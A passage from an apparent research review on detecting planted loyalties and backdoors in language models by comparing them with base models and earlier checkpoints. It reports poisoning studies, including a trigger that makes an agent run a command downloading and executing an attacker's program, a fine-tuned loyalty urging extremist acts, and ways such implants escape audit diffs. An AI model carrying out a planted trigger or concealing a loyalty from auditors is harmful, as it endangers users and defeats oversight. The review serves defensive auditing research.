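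The planted behavior was a fixed command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. One trigger was a rare string of symbols in the text that the agent reads. The other was a file path containing Anthropic's name, which could come up in normal work without any help from the attacker. The next table shows the percentage of prompts containing the trigger for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, averaged over three training runs.

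| Trigger and model size | Base model | After example conversations | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6B | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 |
| File path, 1.7B | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 |
| File path, 4B | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Rare string, 4B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |

Counting an attack as successful if it works once in 32 attempts favors the attacker, but it is reasonable for an agent that many people use many times. On a single attempt, the finished 4B agent produced the command 50.9 percent of the time after the file path and 1.8 percent of the time after the rare string. The finished agents never produced it on ordinary requests. When the researchers removed the trigger from the rare-string prompts, the rate was at most 0.06 percent of attempts. The file-path trigger worked equally well on paths that were not in the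 poisoned data. Clean models never produced the command, with or without a trigger.

The jump after the first stage is the important result for model diffing, because the clean conversations contained nothing about the command. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. Fine-tuning taught it the format, which allowed it to show the behavior it had learned in pretraining. This is a measured example of the latent case described earlier.

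An auditor who compared the 4B agent with its base would miss the planted behavior if none of the test prompts contained a suitable file path, because both models would behave normally. If some prompts did contain one, the agent would produce the command far more often than the base, and the auditor would probably suspect the post-training data, which was clean. Comparing the weights might mislead the auditor in the same way, since both models probably contain the link between the path and the command.

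Even with the right prompts, the result could depend on chance. The three 4B base models differed only in their random seeds, yet their rates ranged from 1.3 to 85.0 percent. The three finished agents all had rates between 87.9 and 96.7 percent. In the run with the highest base rate, the comparison would show an increase of at most 12 points, so the backdoor would look mostly inherited from the base model. In the run with the lowest, the increase would be at least 86 points, and post-training would seem to have caused nearly all of the backdoor.

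### Whether poison visibly damages the base

Hu and colleagues found no sign that poisoning made base models worse at ordinary tasks. At 4B parameters, the poisoned base models averaged 58.5 percent on five standard benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3 percent. Lower scores would have let auditors spot a bad reference without knowing what the attacker had planted.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how such damage grows with the dose. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, on clean text. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the training data and $\Delta$ the relative increase in perplexity over a matching clean model. Their training runs roughly followed

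$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and on how long it has trained, and $a$ is not a whole number.

A simple argument gives $a = 2$. Clean training brings the weights to a minimum of the prediction error. A small dose of poison moves them a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near a smooth minimum the error rises with the square of the distance. Halder and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth model of training gives a whole-number power, normally 2, so the measured exponents need another explanation.

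They propose that rare examples are responsible. If a few unusual examples carry much of the information, a model that learns from them also becomes more open to poison. In a simplified mathematical model that they can solve exactly, a parameter $q$ describes how rare the extreme examples are. The exponent relating damage to the amount of poison is $q/(q+2)$ if the amount of data stays in proportion to the number of dimensions, and $2 - 2/q$ if data are far more plentiful. For $q = 3$ these exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so cutting the poison tenfold would reduce the damage by a factor of about 4 or 22, instead of the 100 expected from the simple argument.

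The theory does not address whether a backdoor works or survives post-training. Halder and colleagues also used larger doses than the studies of attacks do. The theory is hard to apply in an audit because measuring $\Delta$ requires a clean version of the base model, with the same design and amount of training. An auditor who had one would use it as the reference.

### Broader dispositions

A serious loyalty would affect many kinds of decisions, unlike a preference between two printer brands. The closest test of such a broad effect is *Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice, Radmard and colleagues, although it involved no principal. They trained 6.9B-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1 percent of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, or badly, when the stakes are high. They then tested the models on thousands of two-option dilemmas. In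 one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it faithful to the official goals or to the AI's own.

The base model without synthetic documents chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time. Documents about well-behaved AI lowered that rate to 9 percent, and documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51 percent. The documents about well-behaved AI had almost as strong an effect on dilemmas that none of them covered, but the documents about badly behaved AI had no effect on those dilemmas.

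All the models then had the same post-training, with more than two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When a system prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34 percent of the time, and the model with the good documents chose it 9 percent of the time. The model with the bad documents also chose it less often than the ordinary one. But when Tice and colleagues added bad documents only toward the end of base training, the finished model chose the misaligned option more often than the ordinary one.

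The model pretrained with the good documents is the clearest real example of cancellation. It scored 9 percent before post-training. After post-training, it scored 9 percent with the system prompt and slightly more without it. Comparing it with its own base would therefore show almost nothing, although its pretraining data had made it very different from the ordinary model. The hidden influence here was beneficial, but the subtraction would also cancel a harmful one that persisted equally well.

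Fine-tuning can also plant a disposition that is both broad and conditional. In one experiment, *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human characters. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character started giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9 percent of the rude conversations.

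In another experiment, the open model Kimi-K2.6 was trained on stories in which a character's body language hinted at a dislike of spreadsheets, though the character never said so and gave good advice about them. The assistant became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. Models can evidently pick up a preference that no character in the training text states. However, these stories were the last thing the models trained on, and the sabotage stories made up 1.7 percent of their training set. The same stories scattered through a pretraining corpus might have a much weaker effect, or none after post-training.

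### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement over persistence would be explained if post-training mainly removes behaviors it trains against. Safety training discourages harmful compliance, and Zhang and colleagues' harmful-compliance attack failed. The simulated alignment discouraged answering in German, and the German backdoor nearly vanished. Ordinary post-training does not discourage gibberish after a strange string or a download command after a file path, and both behaviors survived. By this reasoning, a brand preference should survive, because few post-training examples compare HP with Epson. It did survive in Zhang and colleagues' models, but Graf and colleagues' larger models lost most of it, so the explanation is incomplete.

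The studies also conflict over model size. The file-path backdoor became much stronger between 0.6B and 1.7B parameters, while Graf and colleagues found that less of the brand preference survived as models approached 1.3B. These size ranges overlap, so some other factor must determine the direction of the trend. Perhaps fine-tuning on conversations rewrites a preference that shows up in everyday questions and answers, and larger models learn the new style more thoroughly. Fine-tuning would have little to correct in a backdoor that is inactive without its trigger. Nobody has tested this explanation. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors lasted better in larger models, but those backdoors were planted during fine-tuning.

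The amount of post-training is the least understood factor. Zhang and colleagues got different results from Graf and colleagues for the same kind of preference, possibly because they used different conversation data, and neither group varied the amount of post-training. Hu and colleagues' reinforcement learning slightly reduced the rare-string backdoor, but it used only 200 tasks, far fewer than commercial developers use. The disposition in *Alignment Pretraining*, however, survived about 4 billion tokens of conversation.

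Experiments in which the planted behavior survived post-training matter more to an auditor than those in which it did not, because an attacker can choose a kind of behavior that lasts. The evidence does not justify assuming that a given loyalty would survive in a frontier model, but auditors still cannot treat clean post-training as proof that nothing planted during pretraining remains.

### Two experiments nobody seems to have run

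No published study appears to have used pretraining data to plant a broad, strategic loyalty that leaves the model to judge when and how to help its principal. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the nearest experiment, in which a model encourages users to act on extremist plans, including violent ones, if doing so would benefit a certain politician, and otherwise behaves like a normal assistant. But the researchers planted this loyalty by fine-tuning, after pretraining, and required that the original model not have it, so there is a difference between the two models for a comparison to find.

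Researchers disagree about how much poisoned data it would take to plant a strategic loyalty. A capable model has already learned what a well-known government or company wants and how a covert supporter would behave, so the poisoned data might only need to specify whom to favor. *Story Imprinting* gives this view some support. But a model that has learned what a principal wants won't necessarily pursue it in situations that the training data didn't cover.

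More demanding behaviors seem to need more poisoned documents. While 250 documents were enough for gibberish, none of the agents that Hu and colleagues tested at that dose produced download commands. With 2,500 documents, the 4B agent produced the command on 1.4 percent of prompts with the rare string, in a single run. The command is a fixed text that a model can memorize, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether a behavior that adapts to the situation would last as well.

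The other missing experiment is a diff between a poisoned base and its own descendant. Petrowitsch and colleagues started from a benign base, and no published study appears to have diffed a poisoned one. Predictions of the result therefore rest on subtraction and on behavioral scores measured for other purposes. Those scores suggest a large drop for Graf and colleagues' brand preferences, a large increase for most of the 4B agents, and almost no change for the well-behaved model in *Alignment Pretraining*.

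This experiment may not require new pretraining. Zhang and colleagues said they would release 105 checkpoints, covering seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three stages of training. Each poisoned base has two descendants, one after fine-tuning on conversations and one after preference training. Researchers could apply the weight, activation and output methods to each pair of poisoned base and descendant, and to the matching clean pairs, then compare how high words such as "HP" rank. If they rank no higher for the poisoned pairs, the planted preference has canceled out of the comparison. If they rank higher, post-training has disturbed the preference enough to leave a trace an auditor could use.

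## Where favoritism enters deployed models

The more of its favoritism a deployed model acquires before post-training, the more a comparison with its base model misses. Two papers from May 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about where models' favoritism toward China comes from. One traces it to pretraining text, and the other to what developers do after pretraining.

### State media in the pretraining data

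Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, ran six studies, five of them on China. They began with two collections of text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. One held 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts, and the other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched for this text in CulturaX, a public training dataset of web crawls with about 190 million Chinese documents. They counted a document as a match if it shared many five-word sequences with a state article, and set the threshold where human readers usually concluded that one text had copied from the other, or both from a third.

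About 3.1 million documents (1.64 percent) matched, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28 to almost 24 percent depending on the keyword, while documents about soccer or the weather stayed near the overall rate. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would keep most of the material.

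Companies do not publish what their commercial models trained on, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models had memorized the text. They picked a thousand 20-word phrases typical of the state articles, gave each model the first ten words, and counted how often it produced a near copy of the rest. Five GPT and Claude models did so for 3 to almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The models must have been trained on this text at some stage, probably pretraining, because that stage includes news articles in bulk.

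The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, whose original training data included very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version was trained on scripted news, another on state-controlled but unscripted news on similar topics from the same period, and a third on general Chinese web text. Every version was then fine-tuned on the same English instructions. GPT-4o judged whether each version's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favorable to China's government than those of a version trained without the extra documents. If the documents had no effect, the answers would be judged more favorable 50 percent of the time.

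After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favorable answers almost 80 percent of the time. The other two corpora also raised the figure, but by less, so Chinese text in general explains part of the effect and the state's scripts add to it. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on scripted news replied that "China is a democratic country", while the version trained on web text and the version without extra documents both said that it is an autocracy.

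The preference survived the English fine-tuning, so a comparison with the base could miss it too. The effect may be weaker in ordinary training, because the state articles came last in this model's pretraining, and Waight and colleagues note that late examples probably influence a model more than early ones.

Outsiders cannot retrain commercial models, so the remaining studies examined the models' answers for signs of the same process. If Chinese text is the source of the favoritism, a model should praise China's government more when asked in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, translated so that both appeared in the same language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable 75.3 percent of the time on questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

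When a language model judged the answers, the gap was wider for larger models: 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus; 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o. The gap also appeared when Waight and colleagues used questions that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The sixth study extended the test to 37 countries where at least 70 percent of the national language's speakers live. The less press freedom a country had, the more favorable to its government the answers in its own language tended to be, compared with those in English.

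These last three studies examined only finished models, so on their own they cannot show at which stage the language gap arose. Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their six results has other possible explanations, but argue that state media influence best explains all six.

In a side result from the same study, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave more favorable answers about China than GPT-4o did on 99 percent of the prompts, in English as well as in Chinese. GPT-4o's training data apparently included Chinese state media too, so a gap that large in English suggests that the developer's choices, or the rules the developer works under, also contribute to favoritism.

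### Political skew in open training data

A few developers publish their training data, which lets researchers compare a model's opinions with the text it was trained on. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled six datasets used to train OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six, by a factor of 1.66 to 2.55 in the pretraining corpora. In OLMo 3's post-training data, the ratio was 6.28 for the example conversations and 4.46 for the preference pairs, although political documents of either kind were rarer there.

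They then compared each dataset's positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with those of the model trained on it. The average correlation was 0.88. The base version of OLMo 3 already correlated at 0.92 with its main pretraining corpus, and the version fine-tuned on conversations correlated at 0.96 with that data. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant, because the model gave too many invalid answers.

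The base model's high correlation suggests that its political lean comes from pretraining, but it is weaker evidence about the training stage than it looks. All six datasets lean the same way on the eight issues, and the four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model that matches one of them will also match the others, including those it was not trained on. Correlation also ignores how strong the positions are, so a model with the same positions at a tenth of the strength would score just as high. The base models' positions were weaker and less consistent than the post-trained models' positions, so a diff of the two would show only the increase.

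### Seven base models and their chat versions

The case that favoritism enters during post-training rests on comparisons between base and finished models. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested the base and chat versions of seven open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from seven developers in the United States, France and China. Each question describes a conflict between two countries. In one question, a military plane from one country enters the other's airspace and is shot down. One government blames a navigation error, and the other calls the incursion deliberate. The model answers A or B to choose which country acted more justifiably.

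Bladon and Bent asked models about 28 pairs of countries in English, French and Chinese, and swapped the countries' order to cancel any preference for the letter A. They also asked which country had acted less justifiably, because a model with a real preference should then choose the other country. They kept the 31 of the 79 scenarios in which the answer usually switched.

They did not count answers, but read off the probability that the model gave to each letter. For China, the score is

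$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{P(\text{China})}{P(\text{other country})}.$$

A score of zero means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favor, and +3 means about 20 to 1. The base version of Qwen 2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, scored −0.15 in English, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The chat version scored +2.91. If only the two possible answers count, the probability of siding with China rose from about 46 percent to about 95 percent.

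The table gives the English scores that Bladon and Bent report for the four Chinese models.

| Model and developer | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B, Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 7B, Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 9B, 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

The three Western models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4) all moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Of the seven models, all but Yi moved in the direction one might expect from their developer's nationality, but only Qwen ended up clearly favoring China.

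Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible weakened its preference but did not remove it. In Bladon and Bent's test, its score on the "more justifiable" question fell from +3.09 to +1.37. Qwen also favored an invented country called Zhaodong and disfavored another called Bretherland. It had no facts about either, so it must have relied on associations with how the names sound. It probably learned those associations in pretraining. If so, the preference that appeared after post-training draws on knowledge that the base model shares.

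The evidence about Qwen is much stronger than the evidence about developers in general. If each shift were equally likely to go in either direction, a result at least as lopsided as six out of seven would occur with probability 0.125. A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives a p-value of 0.032. The six include GLM 4, although Bladon and Bent exclude its base model from their claim that base models are nearly neutral. Without GLM 4, the count is five out of six, and the first probability rises to about 0.22.

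More seriously, the test may not detect a base model's preferences. Bladon and Bent say they cannot distinguish post-training that creates a bias from post-training that makes an existing bias show up in their test. Six of the seven base models put at least 99 percent of their probability on A or B, so they could handle the format. The seventh, Mistral, put only 0.04 percent on the two letters, so its score means very little. But even a model that can handle the format may pick a letter without applying whatever it has absorbed about the two countries. Gupta and colleagues' work on hints showed how easily a base model can seem to lack a tendency when the prompt does not suit it.

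The size of the preference also depends on the test. When Qwen's chat version had to explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before answering, its score fell to +0.84. The scenarios leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where Bladon and Bent expect Chinese models' preferences to be strongest.

### GLM 4 and the meaning of "base"

Bladon and Bent measured how widely each model's preferences varied from country to country. For six of the seven base models, this spread was between 2.4 and 8.9 percentage points, and post-training increased it. GLM 4's base model had a spread of 19.9 points and leaned against China more than any other base model, and post-training reduced its spread to 3.8 points. Bladon and Bent suspected that this base checkpoint had already learned from instruction data, examples of requests and responses like those in post-training. They could not verify this from the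 public release, so they reported GLM 4 separately.

The model card, *glm 4 9b hf*, calls the checkpoint "the base version of GLM-4-9B". The technical report *ChatGLM* (2024) lists webpages, Wikipedia, books, code and research papers as the sources of the pretraining corpus of about ten trillion tokens. The list does not include instruction data, but Zhipu added some on mathematics, reasoning and code during GLM-4-9B's pretraining. For that reason, its benchmark table for the base model includes Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, as well as other base models. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the report on a later Zhipu model, states explicitly that the base "has not been trained on instruction data".

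The instruction data supports Bladon and Bent's suspicion but does not explain the political result, because exercises in mathematics and code have no obvious bearing on which country was right to shoot down a plane. The lean against China may have come from the web text, other material that Zhipu has not described, or the way this model handles the test.

An auditor who used this checkpoint as the reference would correctly find that post-training moved GLM 4 toward China by 1.36, but might conclude that the finished model favors China, when it is almost neutral. The auditor would also learn nothing about the −1.47, which entered before the checkpoint. The label "base" identifies a checkpoint's place in a developer's release but does not guarantee what went into it, so an auditor cannot assume a model is a clean reference just because its developer calls it a base.

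### Partisanship before and after instruction tuning

Research on American politics also attributes much of the visible lean to post-training. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 rounds of a large voter survey to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They placed the models on the same scale as the voters, with negative scores on the Democratic side. On the 2022 questions, two of the three base models scored near the center, while all three tuned versions scored around −2.75, compared with an average of −3.06 for voters who called themselves strong Democrats.

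Llama was the exception, because its base model already scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions. Tuning moved it another 1.0 point to the left, so a comparison with the base would reveal only 1.0 point of its leftward lean of about 2.7. Qwen moved 3.4 points from a base near the center, so the same comparison would reveal nearly all of its lean.

A base model can score near the center and still have partisan content. Aldahoul and colleagues found that their base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the tuned versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. Tam's study of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B suggests how such a mixture arises. When the prompt began "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base model continued in the voice of that conservative think tank. When it began "Abortion access in America should be", the model continued with "a right, not a privilege".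 The base model can write as a partisan of either side depending on the prompt, so its average over many questions can be moderate even if few of its answers are.

Tam also looked at how post-training affects this content. Earlier research had found a direction in the activations of Llama's post-trained version that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats. Across 84 prompts, scores along this direction had a range of 1.75 in the base model and 0.40 in the post-trained model. Five features linked to recognizable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden, were active on some prompts in the base model but on none in the post-trained model.

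When Tam artificially strengthened the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programs "a joke", while the post-trained model still described them neutrally. But in the earlier research, pushing the post-trained model along the whole partisan direction did produce partisan text. Tam concludes from these results, which come from one model, that post-training leaves the structure in place and only disconnects it from the output. Tam also warns that the base model's scores along the partisan direction do not reliably indicate left or right, because the direction was learned from the post-trained version.

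The finished Llama that Tam tested gave balanced answers, while the one Aldahoul and colleagues tested answered like a Democrat. The models differ in size, but Tam suggests the kind of question also matters. Aldahoul and colleagues required the model to support or oppose each policy, so it could not present both sides. Tam let the model continue a sentence freely, and it usually listed several points of view.

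In a third kind of test, post-training had the opposite effect. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, wrote sentences that contain enough evidence to settle a question, then changed only the name. In one, a country publishes an ambitious policy plan but can't support its funding claims when partners ask for proof. The right label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. Across 16 models, they found that the labels favored left-wing politicians, Western companies and richer Western countries, and that instruction tuning reduced the bias.

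If tuning reduced the bias, at least some of it existed before tuning. In these tasks the model classifies text, sometimes after seeing examples, which may suit a base model better than being asked for an opinion. Alternatively, base models may be worse at using the evidence in the sentence and so rely more on the name. Tuning would then lower the measured bias by making the model better at using that evidence, even if its underlying bias about Algeria stayed the same.

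### How far the findings can be reconciled

Waight and colleagues measured the language gap in commercial models only after post-training. Bladon and Bent measured the gap before post-training by questioning base models in English and Chinese. All seven base models were more favorable to China in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81 log-odds. The gap averaged 0.32 for the base models and 0.52 for the chat versions, a difference that was not statistically significant.

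Bladon and Bent treat this as a reason not to claim that post-training widens the gap. It is also evidence for Waight and colleagues' account, since the gap seems to exist before post-training. If each base model's direction were random, all seven would agree only 1 time in 64. But the evidence is modest, because most of the gaps are small and the two largest are in GLM 4 and Mistral, the base models with the least reliable scores.

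The two papers can therefore both be largely right, because they measure different things. Waight and colleagues mostly measure how much a model's attitude to China changes with the language of the question. Bladon and Bent's main result concerns which country a model favors within one language. Pretraining could produce a small language gap in nearly every model, and a developer's post-training could then add a larger preference that applies in every language. Qwen fits this description only partly. Its chat version favored China strongly in both languages, but less in Chinese (+1.92) than in English (+2.91). State media in the Chinese training data would not explain why the preference was weaker in Chinese.

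The choice of topic may account for more of the disagreement. Waight and colleagues asked about leaders and political institutions, the topics on which they found the most state-written text. Bladon and Bent used generic incidents that no newspaper had reported, so a model had to apply a general attitude rather than repeat a position from its training text. Training text probably has the most influence on answers to questions it discusses directly. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Communist Party in Qwen3-8B, but this does not resolve the disagreement because they did not establish when the model acquired it.

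The language gap was wider in the larger commercial models, and Elbouanani and colleagues also found that bias grows with scale. Bladon and Bent's nearly neutral base models have at most 9 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the base models behind the leading commercial systems. Outsiders cannot test those base models.

The share of favoritism that a base-model diff misses therefore varies widely. It is close to zero for Qwen's preference in English, but more than half for Llama 3.1 70B on the 2022 survey and for the average language gap. An auditor who asked only in English would not detect the language gap. One who asked in both languages but looked only at the difference from the base model would measure a gap of about 0.2 instead of the full 0.52.

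These explanations would be easier to separate if someone asked Bladon and Bent's fourteen models Waight and colleagues' questions, both as chat and as plain text to continue. Bladon and Bent also suggest repeating their own test on a model such as OLMo, whose developer publishes checkpoints from every stage of training. That could show which part of post-training moves the preference, which they could not determine for any of the seven models.

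### Absorbed bias and planted loyalties

None of these findings is evidence of a secret loyalty. China's Publicity Department wrote its scripts to influence newspaper readers, and the articles in the study date from 2012 to 2022, mostly before chatbots were in wide use. Waight and colleagues believe the influence on models has so far been "indirect and unintentional". Bladon and Bent likewise cannot tell whether Alibaba wanted Qwen to side with China or the preference was a side effect of training for something else.

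The findings show that a route for planting a loyalty exists. Millions of state-written documents reach public training data, mostly through sites the state does not own, and a modest amount of this text can shift a model's answers in a way that survives at least light post-training. Waight and colleagues compare the mechanism to data poisoning without the intent, and warn that governments now have a reason to use it deliberately. But the bias they measured is broad and easy to notice by asking the same question in two languages. An attacker could try to plant a narrower loyalty that stays inactive without a trigger, and the frequency of absorbed bias can't be used to estimate how often that has happened.

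Absorbed bias also makes a planted loyalty harder to recognize. If ordinary training often leaves a model with some preference between countries, finding one is weak evidence that someone planted it. The auditor has to know how much favoritism to expect from a model of that kind, and the expected range can be wide. In Bladon and Bent's test, the four Chinese chat models scored from −0.72 to +2.91. A planted preference that raised any of the three lower scores by 0.5 would leave that score well inside the range.

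## Comparing the reference with earlier checkpoints and independently trained models

An auditor who doubts a reference can compare it with an earlier checkpoint from the same training run or with a model from a different developer. The earlier checkpoint is similar enough to the reference that there are few differences to examine, but it may have the same loyalty. The attacker may never have had access to the other developer's model, but that model will also differ from the reference in thousands of harmless ways.

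### When a belief flips between checkpoints

Earlier checkpoints help most if the loyalty appeared at a particular point in training. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, studied how false beliefs develop over successive checkpoints. They continued the pretraining of Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5B to 7B parameters on a purpose-built corpus about 52 facts. Some passages gave the right answer and others a plausible wrong one, such as that the tiger is the fastest animal. At each checkpoint they measured the model's preference between the two answers as

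$$\Delta LL = \log p(\text{right answer}) - \log p(\text{wrong answer}),$$

so a negative value means the model prefers the wrong one.

When 10 percent of the passages were false, the models chose the wrong answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. At 50 percent false, the rate was 27 to 33 percent, and at 90 percent or more it exceeded 55 percent. These are shares of a small corpus that covers only the tested facts, so 10 percent means one in ten statements about a fact, not a tenth of the web. An attacker promoting a company might face less contradicting text, because few web pages say that two rival printers are equally good.

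The models' preferences held steady for many checkpoints and then flipped quickly. A jump like that would narrow an auditor's search. For example, the open model family Pythia has 154 public snapshots, most of them 1,000 training steps apart. Each 1,000 steps covers about 2 billion of the 286 billion training tokens, so an auditor who found a jump between two such neighboring snapshots could start with less than 1 percent of the training data.

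The responsible text might still lie outside that interval. Churina and colleagues suggest that a false association builds up unnoticed until it passes a threshold, so the flip would come later than the first poisoned documents. Some of the abruptness may also come from the scoring. If $\Delta LL$ falls steadily from +2 to −2, a count of right and wrong preferences doesn't change until $\Delta LL$ crosses zero. An auditor who plots $\Delta LL$ itself could see the drift earlier.

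### Dating a feature with a crosscoder

Measuring a preference at every checkpoint requires knowing which question to ask. A crosscoder, the shared dictionary of features described earlier, can search for differences between checkpoints without a question chosen in advance. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, which works for any number of models or checkpoints.

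Each model $m$ reads the same text $x$ and produces activations $a^m(x)$. The crosscoder combines them into a single list of feature strengths,

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_m W^m_{\text{enc}}\, a^m(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Bigr),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. From this one list it reconstructs every model's activations, using a separate decoder for each:

$$\hat a^m(x) = W^m_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^m_{\text{dec}}.$$

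Training minimizes

$$L = \sum_m \lVert a^m(x) - \hat a^m(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_m \lVert w^m_i\rVert,$$

where $w^m_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ contributes to model $m$. The first part penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second charges for every active feature in proportion to the lengths of its directions, with $\lambda$ setting the price. If a feature is of no use in reconstructing model $m$, the cheapest solution is to shrink $w^m_i$ to almost nothing. The length of $w^m_i$ therefore indicates how strongly model $m$ has the feature.

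In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied this to 32 snapshots of Pythia and obtained a growth curve for each feature. Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and then lasted for more than 60 percent of the snapshots. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

An auditor could look for features that appear at odd times. If a feature for company X appeared at step 90,000, long after the features for its rivals, the auditor would want to know what data the model had just been trained on. The spacing of the snapshots limits how precisely the auditor can identify that data. Late in training, the snapshots Ge and colleagues used are almost 14,000 steps apart, or about 27 billion tokens.

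A new feature for X may mean only that the model has learned what X is. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, came closer to what an auditor needs by measuring how much each feature affects a chosen behavior. They used sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject, switched off one feature at a time, and recorded how far the model's preference for the correct verb changed. Calling that effect $E^c_i$ for feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$, they computed each checkpoint's share of the total:

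$$\frac{|E^c_i|}{\sum_{c'} |E^{c'}_i|}.$$

In a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, the importance of a feature for the word "woman" fell and then partly recovered, with shares of 0.55 after 1 billion training tokens, 0.10 after 4 billion and 0.34 after 286 billion. Accuracy leveled off after 4 billion tokens, but the features responsible for it kept changing, which a test of behavior alone would have missed.

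The same procedure should work if matched questions about X and a rival replace the verbs, but nobody seems to have tried it on a planted preference. Bayazit and colleagues warn that their conclusions depend on which checkpoints they chose and that features from very early checkpoints are hard to interpret. Comparing three checkpoints of a model this small took about 12 hours on one GPU, and they expect difficulties when comparing many checkpoints of models above 7B parameters.

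### A bias with no starting point

Comparing checkpoints works well for tracing a bias that starts at a definite stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) followed a bias toward harmless options through the published stages of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. On plain text, the bias stayed flat from the base model through fine-tuning on conversations, then jumped during preference training. OLMo 3 32B Think, a related model trained for reasoning, went through the same stages without a jump. Its preference data ranked the quality of reasoning instead of an assistant's conduct, which suggests that the jump came from the data rather than the stage.

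Now suppose that text favoring X is spread evenly through the pretraining data, as the state-written articles in Chinese web crawls may be. Let $g(t)$ run from 0 to 1 as the model learns about X's market, and let $\beta$ be the bias that the text eventually produces. Roughly,

$$F(M_t) \approx \beta\, g(t).$$

The bias grows as fast as the model's knowledge of the subject, as any innocent preference would. No interval between checkpoints stands out, and the data look similar in every interval. Adding up all the changes since the untrained network only reproduces the reference's own score.

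Going back to a very early checkpoint does not help either. A model that knows nothing about X has no opinion of X to measure, and by the time it has one, it has already read some of the biased text. Much of a model's internal structure also settles early. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) found in *Features have life history. And we should care* that features in two small Pythia models appeared and disappeared about 40 times faster in the first 1 percent of training than afterward.

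The directions that models use for character traits also form early. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) prompted checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B to continue descriptions of characters with opposing traits, such as malicious and harmless, and took the difference in average activations between the two. They found a usable direction for malice within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. Adding directions from early checkpoints to the finished, post-trained model still pushed its answers toward the trait. These directions aren't evidence of poisoning, since a model needs to represent malice to predict ordinary fiction. But if a planted loyalty draws on structure that forms this early, very few usable checkpoints predate that structure.

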